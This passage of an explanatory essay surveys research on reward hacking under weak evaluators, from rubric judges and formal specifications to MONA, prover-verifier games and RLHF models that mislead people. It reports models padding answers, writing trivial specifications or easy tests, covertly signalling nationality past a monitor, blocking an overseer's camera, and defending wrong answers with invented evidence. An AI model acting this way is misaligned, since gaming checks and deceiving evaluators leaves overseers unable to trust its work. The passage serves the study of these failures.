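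Such a reversal is most likely when the scores are close together and the wrongly credited criterion has a large weight. Fan and Yoon show that reversals can happen but give no figure for how often they do. An error that occurs equally in every response would have no effect, because it would raise every score and the group's mean by the same amount.

### How MetaRubric tries to prevent it

Instead of asking the judge for one verdict on each criterion, MetaRubric asks for three scores between 0 and 1. *Satisfaction* is whether the response meets the requirement, *coverage* is whether the required information or action is present, and *support* is whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. The credit for a criterion is the lowest of the three:

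$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{sat}}, u_{\text{cov}}, u_{\text{sup}})$$

A judge might still give the stent response 0.8 for both satisfaction and support. But if it gives 0 for coverage, the response scores 0 on the criterion, whereas averaging the three scores would have given 0.53. Coverage alone isn't enough either, because a response that gives the wrong sample size for a study contains a sample size but doesn't satisfy a criterion that asks for the right one.

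MetaRubric also caps the overall rubric score at a separate score for how well the response's claims are supported. It then reduces the capped score by up to half if the response is irrelevant, incoherent or padded.

The same judge gives all these scores in a single reply. If it hallucinates a question about the patient's location in the response, as the science judge hallucinated an answer about larvae, it could also give a high coverage score. MetaRubric therefore has two further checks that make empty answers less rewarding.

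One way to penalize generic answers is to train on pairs of prompts. The second prompt changes a single relevant fact, such as a patient's age from 40 to 60, and its rubric changes to match. A model that gives both patients the same general advice will miss any criterion that depends on age.

The other is a small *reader* model, Qwen3-1.7B, which answers multiple-choice questions using only the response. Fan and Yoon prepare these questions from facts in the reference material, and for training they keep only those that the reader gets wrong without seeing a response. If the response leaves out a fact, the reader lacks the information it needs to answer the question about that fact. A program checks the chosen letter, so no judge has to decide whether the response was good enough. However, the response gets no credit for useful facts that are missing from the reference material.

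MetaRubric also revises the rubric during training. A judge may credit an empty answer under the criterion "considers the patient's location", whereas "asks for the patient's location" is harder to misread. Each revision must improve the judge's agreement with a reference panel on separate responses and pass a check that the requirement hasn't changed. The system also gives somewhat more weight to kinds of criteria that the model often fails.

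### Does it work?

Fan and Yoon compared MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and three variants (DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO) that change how the algorithm turns scores into updates. The table shows two of their four tests. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, and the HealthBench-Hard score measures accuracy in difficult health conversations.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Best variant | MetaRubric |
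|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | **78.4** |
| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | **76.8** |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | **72.0** |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 8.8 | 10.6 | **13.3** | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | **10.3** |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench-Hard | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | **15.7** |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, but it beat the best variant by only 0.2 to 1.8. The test has 500 questions, so a lead of 0.2 points is one question. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might have reversed the closest comparisons.

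The reader could answer 3.2 to 5.7 percentage points more of the questions from MetaRubric's responses than from those of the GRPO-trained models. This suggests that MetaRubric's responses contained more of the required facts. But MetaRubric trained its models to help this reader, so some improvement was to be expected.

Fan and Yoon also removed parts of the system and retrained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Using satisfaction alone, without the coverage and support checks, lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points to 11.8. Keeping those checks but freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2 points to about 9.9, below the 10.6 from ordinary GRPO. The same happened on a set of questions about dental X-rays. In these runs, the minimum rule, the paired prompts and the reader weren't enough to beat ordinary training while the rubric stayed fixed.

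The rubric's final wording didn't explain the gains either. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model with the finished rubric and no further changes, it scored only 9.0. They suggest that the rubric has to change along with the model's mistakes. They may be right, but they ran each version only once, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

All four tests are medical or dental, and a model judged the responses in three of them. Medical rubrics often list definite facts and actions, which suits a reader that answers factual questions. Such questions would be harder to write for an essay or personal advice, where two good answers might have few facts in common.

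### The same errors can make answers longer

Giving credit to empty answers doesn't always lead a model to write shorter or more cautious ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), training with a weak judge made answers much longer, with more factual claims, including more wrong ones. This resembles padding more than caution, but the judge made many of the same mistakes.

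Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. At regular intervals, they had three stronger judges check the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
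| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all the medical criteria. That figure isn't directly comparable because it covers a different set of judgments, but it shows how testing a judge on ordinary answers can be misleading when training searches for the answers that the judge gets wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit. In 18% of them, the judge had inferred a claim that the response never stated. In another 21%, the response was about the right topic but didn't make the required point, much like the stent response. In the largest group, 33%, the response met only one part of a criterion with several parts. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

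The rubrics help explain why the answers grew. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, while less than 9% depended on checking that claims were correct or that unwanted material was absent. A model can therefore score higher by mentioning more things, and each one needs only a few words if the judge accepts a brief mention.

Even accurate grading didn't solve this. After a model was trained on medical prompts with the stronger judge, frontier models using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's for 85.8% of prompts. When they compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less correct, less relevant and much less concise.

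An empty addition can also displace useful content. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in a judge. One version of the judge gave a bonus to any response that contained self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after ordinary training, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

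The model found some planted biases sooner than others. In a set of instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit a bonus for certain words after about 116 steps, but took about 478 to exploit one for self-praise. Early in training, responses with the favoured words were slightly more likely to be good, while those with self-praise were less likely to be. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a useless habit sooner when it often appears alongside good work. General safety advice in medical answers could spread this way, since careful answers often include some.

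### Making the rubric a harder target

Using the strongest available judge throughout training is expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and saved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, for occasional checks. In their medical run, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%.

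Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every response to a prompt. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded less regularly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

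Dropout doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, so an empty sentence still earns a reward on average if the judge credits it whenever a criterion is included. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, and developers could combine the two methods.

Another option is to stop training before the damage becomes serious. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how probable the model finds those answers without it. While this probability keeps rising, the model is still learning to meet the rubric without being shown it. In training with the weak judge, the signal peaked midway, within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop.

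## How can a formal specification be proved correct and say nothing?

A judge model can give credit for content that isn't there. A proof checker avoids that mistake because it approves a program only if every step of a mathematical proof holds. But the proof shows only that the program meets its *specification*, a formal description of what the program should do. If the specification requires nothing, even a perfect checker will approve a useless program.

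A specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* describes the inputs the program has to handle, and the *postcondition* describes what must be true of the output. A program *f* meets the specification if

$$\text{for every input } x: \quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$$

which means that whenever an input meets the precondition *P*, the output meets the postcondition *Q*. The formula doesn't mention what anyone wanted the program for.

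### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers. The table shows which of three programs a perfect checker would approve under five specifications.

| Specification | Sorts the list | Returns the list unchanged | Returns an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ensures true" | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| The output is in order | Approved | Rejected | Approved |
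| The output is a rearrangement of the input | Approved | Approved | Rejected |
| The output is in order and a rearrangement of the input | Approved | Rejected | Rejected |
| The same, but only for lists with fewer than zero items | Approved | Approved | Approved |

"Ensures true" is a postcondition that holds whatever the program returns. An empty list counts as ordered because no two of its numbers are out of order. Only the fourth specification describes sorting, and its wording matters. If it required an ordered list with the same length and the same distinct numbers as the input, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3 and still satisfy it.

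The last specification has the right postcondition but a precondition that no list meets, so it requires nothing of the program. A less strict precondition might allow only lists with at most one item. A program that returned its input unchanged would then pass, because such lists are already sorted. The proof would be valid but, like a narrowed patent claim, would cover very little.

A program that meets a strong postcondition also meets every weaker one it implies. If a model writes specifications for existing programs and is rewarded when the proof succeeds, it therefore does best by writing "ensures true", which holds for any result. If programmers write the specification first, a weak one can let a wrong program pass as proved correct.

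Mathematicians face the same difficulty with proof assistants such as Lean. *SemantEq* (2026) notes that Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the problem it came from.

### Finding empty passes in hardware

Hardware engineers met this problem long before language models. In *model checking*, a program explores the states a design can reach and checks whether a property always holds, such as that every request eventually gets a response. If a bug blocks all requests, this property holds *vacuously*, because there are no requests to respond to. Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that most tools give a counterexample when a property fails but no explanation when it passes.

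*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites IBM's experience that about 20% of properties passed vacuously. Beer and colleagues devised an efficient test for a restricted set of properties. The test replaces part of a property and checks whether the verdict changes. In the example, an engineer could replace "gets a response" with something impossible. If the new property still passes, no request ever arrives, and the original property passed for that reason.

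If a part of a property can only make it easier to satisfy by being true, an engineer needs only two replacements to test whether that part affects the verdict. Replacing the part with "true" makes the property as easy as possible to satisfy, and replacing it with "false" makes it as hard as possible. If the verdict is the same both times, no other replacement could change it.

Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to a wider range of properties and examined the parts of each property more closely. Purandare and Somenzi found in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that a thorough check could add very little to the running time. However, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't consider every vacuous pass a problem, so they may wait a long time for results they don't need.

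Vacuity detection also misses specifications that are weak but not empty. For a correct sorting program, the specification "the output is in order" isn't vacuous, because the program would fail verification if that condition were replaced with an impossible one. But a program that always returned an empty list would also pass. To find this weakness, someone has to test whether the specification rejects a wrong output.

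### SpecRL

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned such tests into a training reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Negative Tests as Completeness Signal for Formal Specification Synthesis*. Their system, SpecRL, trains small Qwen2.5 models to add specifications to existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The models also have to supply hints for the proof, such as facts that stay true each time a loop repeats.

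The reward has four stages, and a specification must pass each stage to reach the next.

| Stage | Points |
|---|---|
| The output contains a valid Dafny file | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 |
| The verifier accepts the program | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects wrong outputs | Up to 0.50, in proportion to the share rejected |

Under these weights, a detailed specification that compiles but fails verification scores 0.20. "Ensures true" would usually pass verification and score 0.50 without rejecting any wrong output. If a perfect specification has probability *p* of passing verification, it scores 0.20 + 0.80*p* on average, which is more than 0.50 only when *p* is above 37.5%. On Huang and colleagues' test programs, 1% to 5% of the untrained models' attempts passed verification.

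Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to trivial specifications such as "ensures true", "*x* equals *x*" or a precondition of "false". They report that without this rule, the model quickly converged on writing them. The model also gets zero reward if it changes the program or tells the verifier to assume something without proof.

The rule doesn't remove the incentive entirely. One of the paper's examples is a program that returns the largest number in a list of non-negative integers, or −1 if the list is empty. The specification "the result is at least −1" isn't trivial in the same way as "ensures true", but it rejects almost nothing. It would still score about 0.50, more than any ambitious specification that fails verification. Only specifications that pass verification and also reject wrong outputs would score higher.

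A language model proposes test inputs, Dafny runs the program on them, and the model changes the results into plausible wrong ones. The table compares two specifications for the largest-number program. The weak one covers only non-empty lists and requires a result at least as large as every item. The strong one also requires the result to be in the list, or to be −1 if the list is empty.

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Strong specification |
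|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Rejects |

Both specifications pass verification, but the weak one scores 0.625 and the strong one scores 1. The weak specification scores lower on the tests because its precondition is too narrow. For example, the precondition excludes the empty list, so the specification allows any output for that input.

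### What the test reward added

Huang and colleagues compared SpecRL with a reward modelled on *Re:Form* (2025), which gives full credit once the verifier can prove that a specification is at least as strong as a reference. That reward gives no extra credit for improving on the reference, which may itself be weak.

In one example, a program searches a list for a name and reports whether it found it. The reference specification required only that a match exist whenever the program reported one, so a program that always answered "not found" would satisfy it. This specification rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs. The specification from the model trained on the reference-based reward also required the program to report any match in the first position, and it rejected 5. The specification from SpecRL's model required the program to report a match exactly when one existed, and it rejected all 8.

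The next table gives average results on 232 longer programs that the models hadn't seen in reinforcement learning. "Before" means after ordinary fine-tuning on Dafny.

| Parameters | Verified: before | Verified: reference reward | Verified: SpecRL | Wrong outputs rejected: before | Wrong outputs rejected: reference reward | Wrong outputs rejected: SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 2.9% | **3.6%** | 16.7% | 17.0% | **19.0%** |
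| 1.5 billion | 1.7% | 3.1% | **4.4%** | 17.8% | 19.5% | **22.2%** |
| 3 billion | 3.8% | 6.6% | **8.0%** | 17.1% | 17.8% | **22.7%** |
| 7 billion | 5.4% | 7.8% | **10.4%** | 18.2% | 17.6% | **24.3%** |

SpecRL did best on both measures at every size. However, the rejection figures include specifications that compiled but failed verification, and these greatly outnumber the verified ones. The models wrote specifications that ruled out more wrong outputs, but users did not necessarily receive that many more proved guarantees.

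Two ablations with the 1.5-billion-parameter model show what each part of the reward did. Without the test reward, the share of wrong outputs rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%, and the share of programs verified from 4.4% to 4.2%. Without the verification reward, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose to 29.4%, but only 1.6% of programs passed verification. Huang and colleagues suggest that these specifications may describe the programs better but are hard to prove. Some may also be false, since the tests contain only wrong outputs and a specification that rejected every output, right or wrong, would get a perfect score.

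Even when the model was trained without the test reward, its specifications rejected more wrong outputs after reinforcement learning than before, so rewarding verification didn't make them weaker overall. The rule against trivial specifications probably helped. A weak specification can also make verification fail when another part of the program depends on it. For example, if the largest-number function guarantees only that its result is at least −1, the verifier can't prove a second function correct when that function needs the result to be in the list.

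### How often do models write weak specifications?

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,081 generated specifications that had passed Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They checked each one for triviality, tested it on correct and incorrect examples, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks.

Most of the others weren't empty. The verifier proved only 104 of the 7,081 trivial, about 1.5%. The comparison with the reference flagged 3,765, but many seemed to be stronger than the reference. In 1,599 cases, Verus proved that the generated specification was at least as strong but couldn't prove the reverse. The opposite happened in 599 cases, which suggests a weaker specification. A failed proof doesn't establish a real difference, so these numbers are approximate.

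Sometimes the reference specification was flawed. For a program that finds the smallest number in an array, all 11 accepted specifications required the result to be in the array, but the reference didn't. When Wang and colleagues added that requirement to the reference, 10 of the 11 became provably equivalent to it.

With GPT-4o, AutoVerus wrote trivial specifications much more often than StarVerus did. AutoVerus got 77.0% of tasks past the verifier and StarVerus 73.4%, but AutoVerus scored 87.4% on the check for postconditions that are always true, compared with 99.6% for StarVerus. Anyone who ranked the two by verifier approval alone would have picked the one that wrote more trivial specifications. AutoVerus's developers had designed it to prove specifications that people supplied, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to write its own.

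*Re:Form* reports similar training failures. Of 115 failures, 60 involved weak specifications, 51 involved specifications the verifier couldn't prove, and only 4 involved trivial ones.

Weak specifications can look reasonable. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), one task called for pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6, though both are divisible by 3. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a verified specification for a program that swaps the case of letters. It requires only that a lowercase letter become a capital letter, so a program that turns "a" into "Q" could satisfy it. Its precondition also excludes "+", which the program is supposed to return unchanged.

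### Theorems that compile but prove nothing

Translating a theorem into Lean can go wrong in the same way. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. The correct translation requires one point where the function is at least as large as at every other point. If a model swaps two phrases, the translation requires only that for every point there be some point where the function is at least as large. That is trivially true, because the second point can be the same as the first. Lean accepts both statements as well formed.

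In *Lean-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had several models translate 1,966 exercises from an algebra textbook. GPT-5 made one attempt at each exercise, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also using GPT-5, kept trying until the code compiled or it ran out of attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged the translations, including those that didn't compile.

| System | Exercises with code that compiled | Faithful translations | Vacuous translations |
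|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one attempt | 44.1% | 45.1% | 2.2% |
| Codex, with retries | 95.5% | 51.2% | 4.6% |

Retrying more than doubled the share of exercises whose translations compiled and doubled the share of vacuous translations, but raised the share of faithful ones by only 6 percentage points. The retries were still useful, because nobody can use a faithful translation that doesn't compile. Lee and colleagues warn that they didn't calibrate the judge against experts, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.

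Some of the vacuous translations had the conclusion "True". In others, the problem was hidden in a definition. For example, a model that defines "constructible with ruler and compass" as "True" can prove that any figure is constructible. GPT-5's translations contained 14 definitions of this kind.

A prover can also exploit a formal statement that accurately captures the question. One exercise asks for the order of each element in a group of 12 elements, meaning the smallest number of copies of the element that add up to zero. If the prover has to fill in the answers, it can define each one as "the order of this element" instead of giving a number, then prove that the two are equal. Lee and colleagues wrote a separate program to check the form of the answers before accepting the proof.

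### What the tests miss

Completeness tests can detect a mistake in a specification only if they include a case that exposes it. Wang and colleagues measured this limit by making small changes to specifications they had already proved equivalent to a reference. Their tests caught 391 of the 394 preconditions that the changes had made too narrow. But 76 of 415 weakened postconditions, or 18%, passed every test because no test included an output that the original rejected and the weakened version allowed. These changes were artificial, so models' own mistakes might be easier or harder to catch.

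Another common method introduces small bugs into the program and checks whether the specification rejects the resulting *mutants*. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) applied this method to conditions that models insert partway through a program. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.89 for valid syntax but only 0.26 for rejecting mutants. One weak condition required a list's length to be at least zero, which is true of every list.

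Both methods treat the original program as correct, even when it is wrong. For example, a sorting program might drop duplicates and turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. SpecRL's tests would treat 1, 3 as correct and might include 1, 3, 3 as a wrong output. A specification of proper sorting would fail verification, while one that described the bug could get a full score. This is acceptable for documenting what a program does, but not for checking whether it does what its users need.

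*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that some model-generated specifications allowed a faulty program to pass verification. This was usually because the fault in the program had misled the model, not merely because the specification was too weak. For GPT-5.5, the fault explained 82% of such cases.

Tests can also lead a specification to require too much. Suppose a search function may return any matching item, and the current program returns the first. A test that counts the second match as wrong rewards a specification that forbids it, and a later, faster version might then fail verification even though it is correct. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) notes that a program has no single canonical specification, and measures completeness by whether a specification can tell correct code from defective code. This measure allows harmless differences, provided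 that whoever chooses the defective examples knows which differences matter to users.

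## What is lost when evaluators approve only what they can check?

Human reviewers and judge models have to follow work before they can assess it, whereas a proof checker can verify a proof too long for anyone to read. The best work is sometimes the hardest to follow, so if evaluators approve only what they understand, authors have a reason to hold back ideas that are correct but unfamiliar.

### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

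*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) examines this in a grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals for work on diseases of the hormone system, and 142 accomplished medical researchers each scored 15 of them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. A random draw decided who scored which proposals, and applicants and reviewers didn't know each other's names.

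To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal about 12 standard keywords. A pair counted as new if no earlier paper in PubMed, a large database of medical research, had combined them. Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by their share of new pairs and analysed 689 scores given to proposals from within the university. Assuming a straight-line relationship, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for its topic, its length and the author's publication record, among other things.

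The straight line hides a more complicated pattern. At low levels of novelty, a little more novelty raised the score, and the drop came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. An applicant who wanted only a high score would therefore propose something slightly new. (The experiment measured how reviewers score proposals, and didn't test whether applicants adjust to them.)

The most novel proposals may have deserved their low scores. Boudreau and colleagues can't rule out that very novel projects have worse prospects on average, because they could randomize the reviewers but not the novelty, and nobody knew how good the proposals really were. They tested two other explanations, and the results supported neither. If reviewers were protecting their own careers, they should have reacted differently to novel proposals close to their own work. If they were simply less sure about novel proposals,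 their scores for those proposals should have varied more. Boudreau and colleagues think that reviewers misread unfamiliar work because they apply knowledge that doesn't fit it.

Reviewers who had published on hormone diseases scored proposals 0.37 points lower than those who hadn't, probably because they noticed more flaws. Ranking the proposals by the scores of the closest experts moved the average proposal about 32 places out of 150. Adding more reviewers wouldn't necessarily help novel proposals, because averaging scores doesn't remove a mistake that most reviewers share.

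### Acting only as an overseer would approve

Some researchers would deliberately accept such losses. In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead chooses whatever action it expects to bring about a certain outcome.

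In chess, such an agent would play the move that the overseer thinks is best, even if a stronger one exists. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how well the agent can do. Christiano proposes starting with simple agents and improving the overseer along with the agent, for example by giving the overseer AI assistants.

In return, mistakes should do less damage with an approval-directed agent. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal may hide the problem and resist correction, since correction would stop it from reaching the goal. An approval-directed agent whose bored overseer rates actions carelessly will act carelessly, but the overseer can notice and fix the problem.

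The ratings still have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a fatal crossing −1,000 and a detour 0.9, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so the agent takes the detour.

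Christiano has also described the main cost of this approach. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument that no physicist can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up everything the AI could achieve only through such arguments.

Whether evaluators should approve only what they can check depends on how much harm a hidden flaw could do. An overseer who rejects every chess move they don't understand loses games for no good reason. The same rule makes more sense for an AI that controls a power grid.

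### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method based on a similar idea. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it is meant for tasks with several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that come later, so an agent can learn to use an early step to make a later check easier to pass. MONA trains each step only on its own reward:

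$$r = r^I + r^A$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's prediction of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. A judge model graded whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the task they covered. The program was rewarded mainly for the share of those tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set in which every test had the same expected output. These tests were like the weak specifications in the previous section, except that the same model wrote both the tests and the program. The programs earned high rewards but did badly on thorough tests that the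 model hadn't seen.

With MONA, the model earned a lower reward but wrote better programs, because writing easy tests in the first step no longer gained it anything in the second. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that it would have room to improve, and this may have affected the size of the difference.

MONA removed one reason to write weak tests, but a judge that grades only correctness could still encourage them within the first step.

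In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the finances of an English applicant more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. With MONA, it scored roughly as well as possible without using nationality.

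In both experiments, MONA lowered the measured reward, but the lost reward had come from cheating. Missing a good plan because the overseer doesn't understand it would be a real loss. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. A program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move, because an overseer would have rated it badly. None of the experiments included a plan this brilliant, so they don't show how much would be lost by missing one.

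The third experiment tested the effect of poor overseer predictions. An agent in a simple grid world had to push one block into a hole, but it could earn more reward by blocking the camera that watched the hole and then pushing in two blocks. Optimizing only one step ahead prevented this. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's predictions, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but looking too far ahead led it back to blocking the camera.

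An overseer could avoid rejecting good but puzzling steps by waiting to see their results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of a model finish the task and using its result as the approval for the first step. The trained model again learned to hint at nationality, this time to the frozen model. Approval based on results can reward both brilliant moves and tricks that nobody understands.

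MONA also can't stop cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers to the tests. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of the time didn't need the method and recommended better monitoring first. They developed it for future systems whose cheating people might not be able to detect.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train a model to present its work so that a weaker evaluator can check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They rewarded a large model, the *prover*, for convincing a much smaller model, the *verifier*, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, labelled right or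 wrong, and repeated the process.

The helpful prover can't succeed through persuasion alone, because the verifier keeps learning to reject whatever the sneaky prover has used to fool it. Training aims to produce a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one, however well the sneaky prover presents it.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. They could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model.

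*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, while the prover trained only on correctness solved about 80%. Making the solutions checkable therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about a quarter. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, while a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They didn't tune the settings for each verifier size, and doing so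 might have changed these results.

Kirchner and colleagues also thought their method might exaggerate the tax, because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two jobs by training one model, the *solver*, only to get correct answers, and another, the *translator*, to rewrite the solver's solutions for a small verifier without changing the answer.

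| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator removed nearly all of the loss in accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check its solutions more easily. They also note that the prover in the ordinary game couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its low score. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that an explanation can make sense in each part yet skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in.

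### When wrong answers become more convincing

Training with a weak evaluator doesn't always make a model overly cautious. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that imitated human approval, then asked people to judge the models' work. Some evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. Others had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

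| Task | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models got more approval, but their accuracy rarely improved. On the story questions, they learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. On the programming task, the reward depended on only the two easiest tests, and the models learned to write faulty programs that also passed the simple tests the evaluators wrote.

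Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding correctness directly. The models were right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, the models had learned to choose the right answer but not to explain it well, so evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems with the story experiment. The program had cut the stories given to the model so short that they lacked the information needed to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model didn't receive the stories, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good.

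Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The reward hacking didn't return, though, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't ask people to judge the outputs.

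*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original team defends hiding the story from the reward model. They argue that this imitated real reviewers, who often have no time to read a long source. If so, the experiment is evidence about evaluators who can't check answers against the source, but weaker evidence about those who can.

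### What makes a model timid or persuasive?

The outcome depends partly on how often the evaluator approves work it can't follow. Suppose an author can submit either a modest result, which the evaluator can check and approves 90% of the time, or an ambitious one that the evaluator can't follow. If the evaluator approves the ambitious result only 50% of the time, an author who wants approval will submit the modest one, even if the ambitious one is correct and far more useful. If the evaluator approves the ambitious result 95% of the time, the author will submit it, but gains nothing by making sure it is correct.

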